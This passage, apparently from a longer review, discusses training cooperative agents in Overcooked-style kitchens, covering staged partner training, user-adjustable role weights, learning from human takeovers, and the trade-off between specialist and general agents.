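People adapt to an agent, but the artificial partners it trains with often don't. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) train an agent in stages to work with partners who adapt. They start with simple hand-designed cooks that each stick to one recipe. Next, they train a second group of cooks to work with the first. A cook in this group doesn't know which recipe its partner will make, so it learns to wait and then follow. Finally, they freeze the second group and train the agent with it. If the agent also waits, nothing gets done, so it learns to choose a recipe and start.

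They tested this in a version of Overcooked with three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side of the kitchen, so neither cook can make it alone, and the two have to settle on a recipe without talking. The agent succeeded 82% of the time with adaptive partners it had not met in training, compared with 63% for the same design trained only with fixed partners. The staged training also raised the average success rates of five other designs, from 35–56% to 68–92%. Three of them beat NestRL's own design, so the gain seems to come mostly from the choice of training partners.

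In a harder version, each partner could make only some of the recipes, and the agent had to find out which. It learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it to see what the partner would do. Partners who could make that recipe fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who couldn't. The agent succeeded in 77% of episodes overall, but it recovered poorly when its first guess was wrong. In those cases, it switched only 61% of the time to a recipe the partner could make, and just 21% of those switches led to a finished salad.

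Twenty-five people then played with this agent and with PACE, the strongest competing agent. Pairs with the NestRL agent delivered the salad in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for pairs with PACE. Success with the NestRL agent also tended to rise over the five episodes of a round, but stayed flat with PACE. People felt less time pressure with the NestRL agent and rated it more adaptive. The two agents differ in design as well as training, so the study doesn't show how much difference people would notice if only the training differed.

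A person also can't take over the agent's work in this kitchen, because they can follow the agent's choice of recipe but can't fetch an ingredient from its side. In a kitchen where one cook can do all the work, the second group of cooks might learn to do whatever the first group does badly, and an agent trained with them could learn to leave that work to them. The staged training changes who the agent practices with, but the reward is still shared.

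The choice of training partners could still help with a weak subtask. If some partners can't deliver, the first row of the reward table applies again, and learning to deliver is worth 90 points a minute to the agent. The harder version of the salad task and *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) already include partners with limited abilities, although both use them to teach an agent to find out what its partner can do.

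### Letting the person choose the role

A designer can also accept the weakness and let the person arrange the work around it. The adjustable agent that McDonald and Gonzalez built works this way. Each training episode begins with a random weight for each of three jobs: putting onions in pots, putting soup in dishes, and delivering it. The agent receives these weights as input, and each time it does a job, it earns that job's weight in addition to the shared reward of 1 per delivered soup. A single agent so trained learns many ways of playing, and a person can later select one by setting each weight to −1 ("discourage"), 0 ("neutral") or 1 ("encourage").

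With a delivery weight of 1, the agent earns 2 for a soup it delivers itself and 1 for a soup its partner delivers, so it has a reason to practice delivering even when the partner would do it. With a weight of −1, the agent earns nothing for its own deliveries and still earns 1 for its partner's, so it learns to leave deliveries alone and do something else. This helps a person who has taken over the deliveries, because taking over is worthwhile only if the agent does other work.

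In a first study, 59 people compared an ordinary self-play agent with this agent, whose settings were hidden and all at neutral. They delivered more dishes with this agent in four of the five kitchens, and mostly preferred it there. The exception was Forced Coordination, where all three weighted jobs are on the same side of the kitchen, so changing the weights did not vary how the cook on the other side passed supplies across.

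In the second study, 116 people could change the agent's settings. On a 21-step scale, they rated the adjustable agent about 1.5 points more effective and 1.4 points more enjoyable than an agent with hidden settings, after controlling for the score. They were also most likely to choose the adjustable agent for their last round. Ratings were higher when people thought the agent had followed its settings, and the difference was larger when they had chosen the settings themselves.

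However, people can control the agent without knowing what it is bad at. Someone who doesn't know that it delivers slowly may encourage it to deliver. People in this study also had to choose the settings before each round began, so they could not respond to a failure until the next round.

### Showing limits and recording takeovers

Designers could have an agent reveal a weakness at the start, while people can still use the knowledge, as the robot did when it failed to lift the full bottle. The study with adjustable settings offers some evidence on simply telling people about an agent. When participants could see the agent's settings but not change them, they rated it 1.8 points more predictable than the agent with hidden settings. Being able to change the settings added almost nothing to that rating. But seeing the settings alone did not make the agent seem significantly more effective or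 enjoyable. The settings described what the agent tended to do, so a label describing a weakness, such as "slow at deliveries", might work differently.

An agent can also learn from the takeover. In robotics, a person often watches a robot work, takes the controls when something goes wrong, and then gives them back. A recording of the takeover shows what to do in the situations that the robot handles badly. The agent doesn't need the shared reward to learn by copying the person's actions, so it can improve at a job even if the person always steps in.

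*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that learns from people's corrections across 96 robots. It labels every moment of a successful run as the robot's action or the person's, and learns to copy only the person's. It also filters out actions around the switch in control, when people hesitate or move abruptly. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), software decided when to switch control, and two rounds of such corrections raised the average success rate on seven tasks by 49.1 percentage points. This took about 74% less extra recording time than collecting complete demonstrations. When people decided when to switch, they sometimes kept control after the trouble was over and recorded actions the robot could already do.

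People's corrections are not always right. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when it stalled, which is sensible, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A robot that copied every correction would often learn actions no better than its own. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats recorded takeovers as a mixture of good and bad examples.

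*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes another method, RLIF, which treats the start of a takeover as a penalty, so the robot learns to avoid whatever made the person step in. RLIF doesn't assume that the person's action was nearly the best one. In a shared kitchen, though, the person might step in because they like delivering, or because they wrongly think the agent is slow. The agent would then get a penalty each time it headed for the serving area, and the training would produce another lazy agent, one that avoids deliveries.

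Designers have reason to record why a person stepped in. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, separates takeovers that prevent harm from those that finish the task, and recommends storing both what the robot was about to do and what the person did. It also warns that a drop in takeovers doesn't necessarily mean the robot has improved, because failures may have increased.

These methods come from supervision, where the person moves the robot's own arm. When the two work side by side, the person acts with their own body, and the robot may not be able to copy what they do. This isn't a problem in Overcooked, where both cooks have the same moves, but a recording of someone lifting a full bottle won't help a robot whose motors are too weak to lift it.

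*Training in Deployment* (2026) updates the robot between attempts while it is still at work, so the person benefits sooner. But they may also have to learn the robot's weaknesses again, as people did with the rescue robot that kept changing its approach.

### An agent for one person or for everyone

If an agent learns from the takeovers of one person, it may come to fit that person and nobody else. Suppose one agent in the invented kitchen has worked for months with someone who makes every delivery. It now fills a pot in 8 seconds and never delivers. Another agent has trained with many partners and does either job in 10 seconds. Each works with two people who stick to one job:

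| Soups per minute | Agent that only fills pots | Agent that does both jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Person who only delivers, in 8 seconds | 7.5 | 6 |
| Person who only fills pots, in 10 seconds | 0 | 6 |

The specialist is the better teammate for the first person but is useless to the second. Biswas and colleagues found a similar pattern with artificial partners. Agents that had learned together succeeded every time with each other but only 18.75% of the time with strangers, and they sometimes failed even when both had settled on the same recipe. With the staged training, success rates were only 5 to 28 percentage points lower with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones.

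Flexibility also takes time, because an agent has to find out who it is working with. In simulated tasks where some ways of working together earned higher rewards than others, Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10% to 50% with partners who could adapt and losses of up to 5% with partners who couldn't. The losses came from trying to persuade a rigid partner to follow a better plan. In one game, their agent kept trying for three to six steps, while most other agents gave in after one to three.

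A restaurant with one permanent cook might reasonably choose the specialist, but a developer who sells the agent to thousands of kitchens could not. A possible compromise is an adjustable role, where the agent keeps its general skills, one person tells it not to handle deliveries, and the next person can change the setting back.
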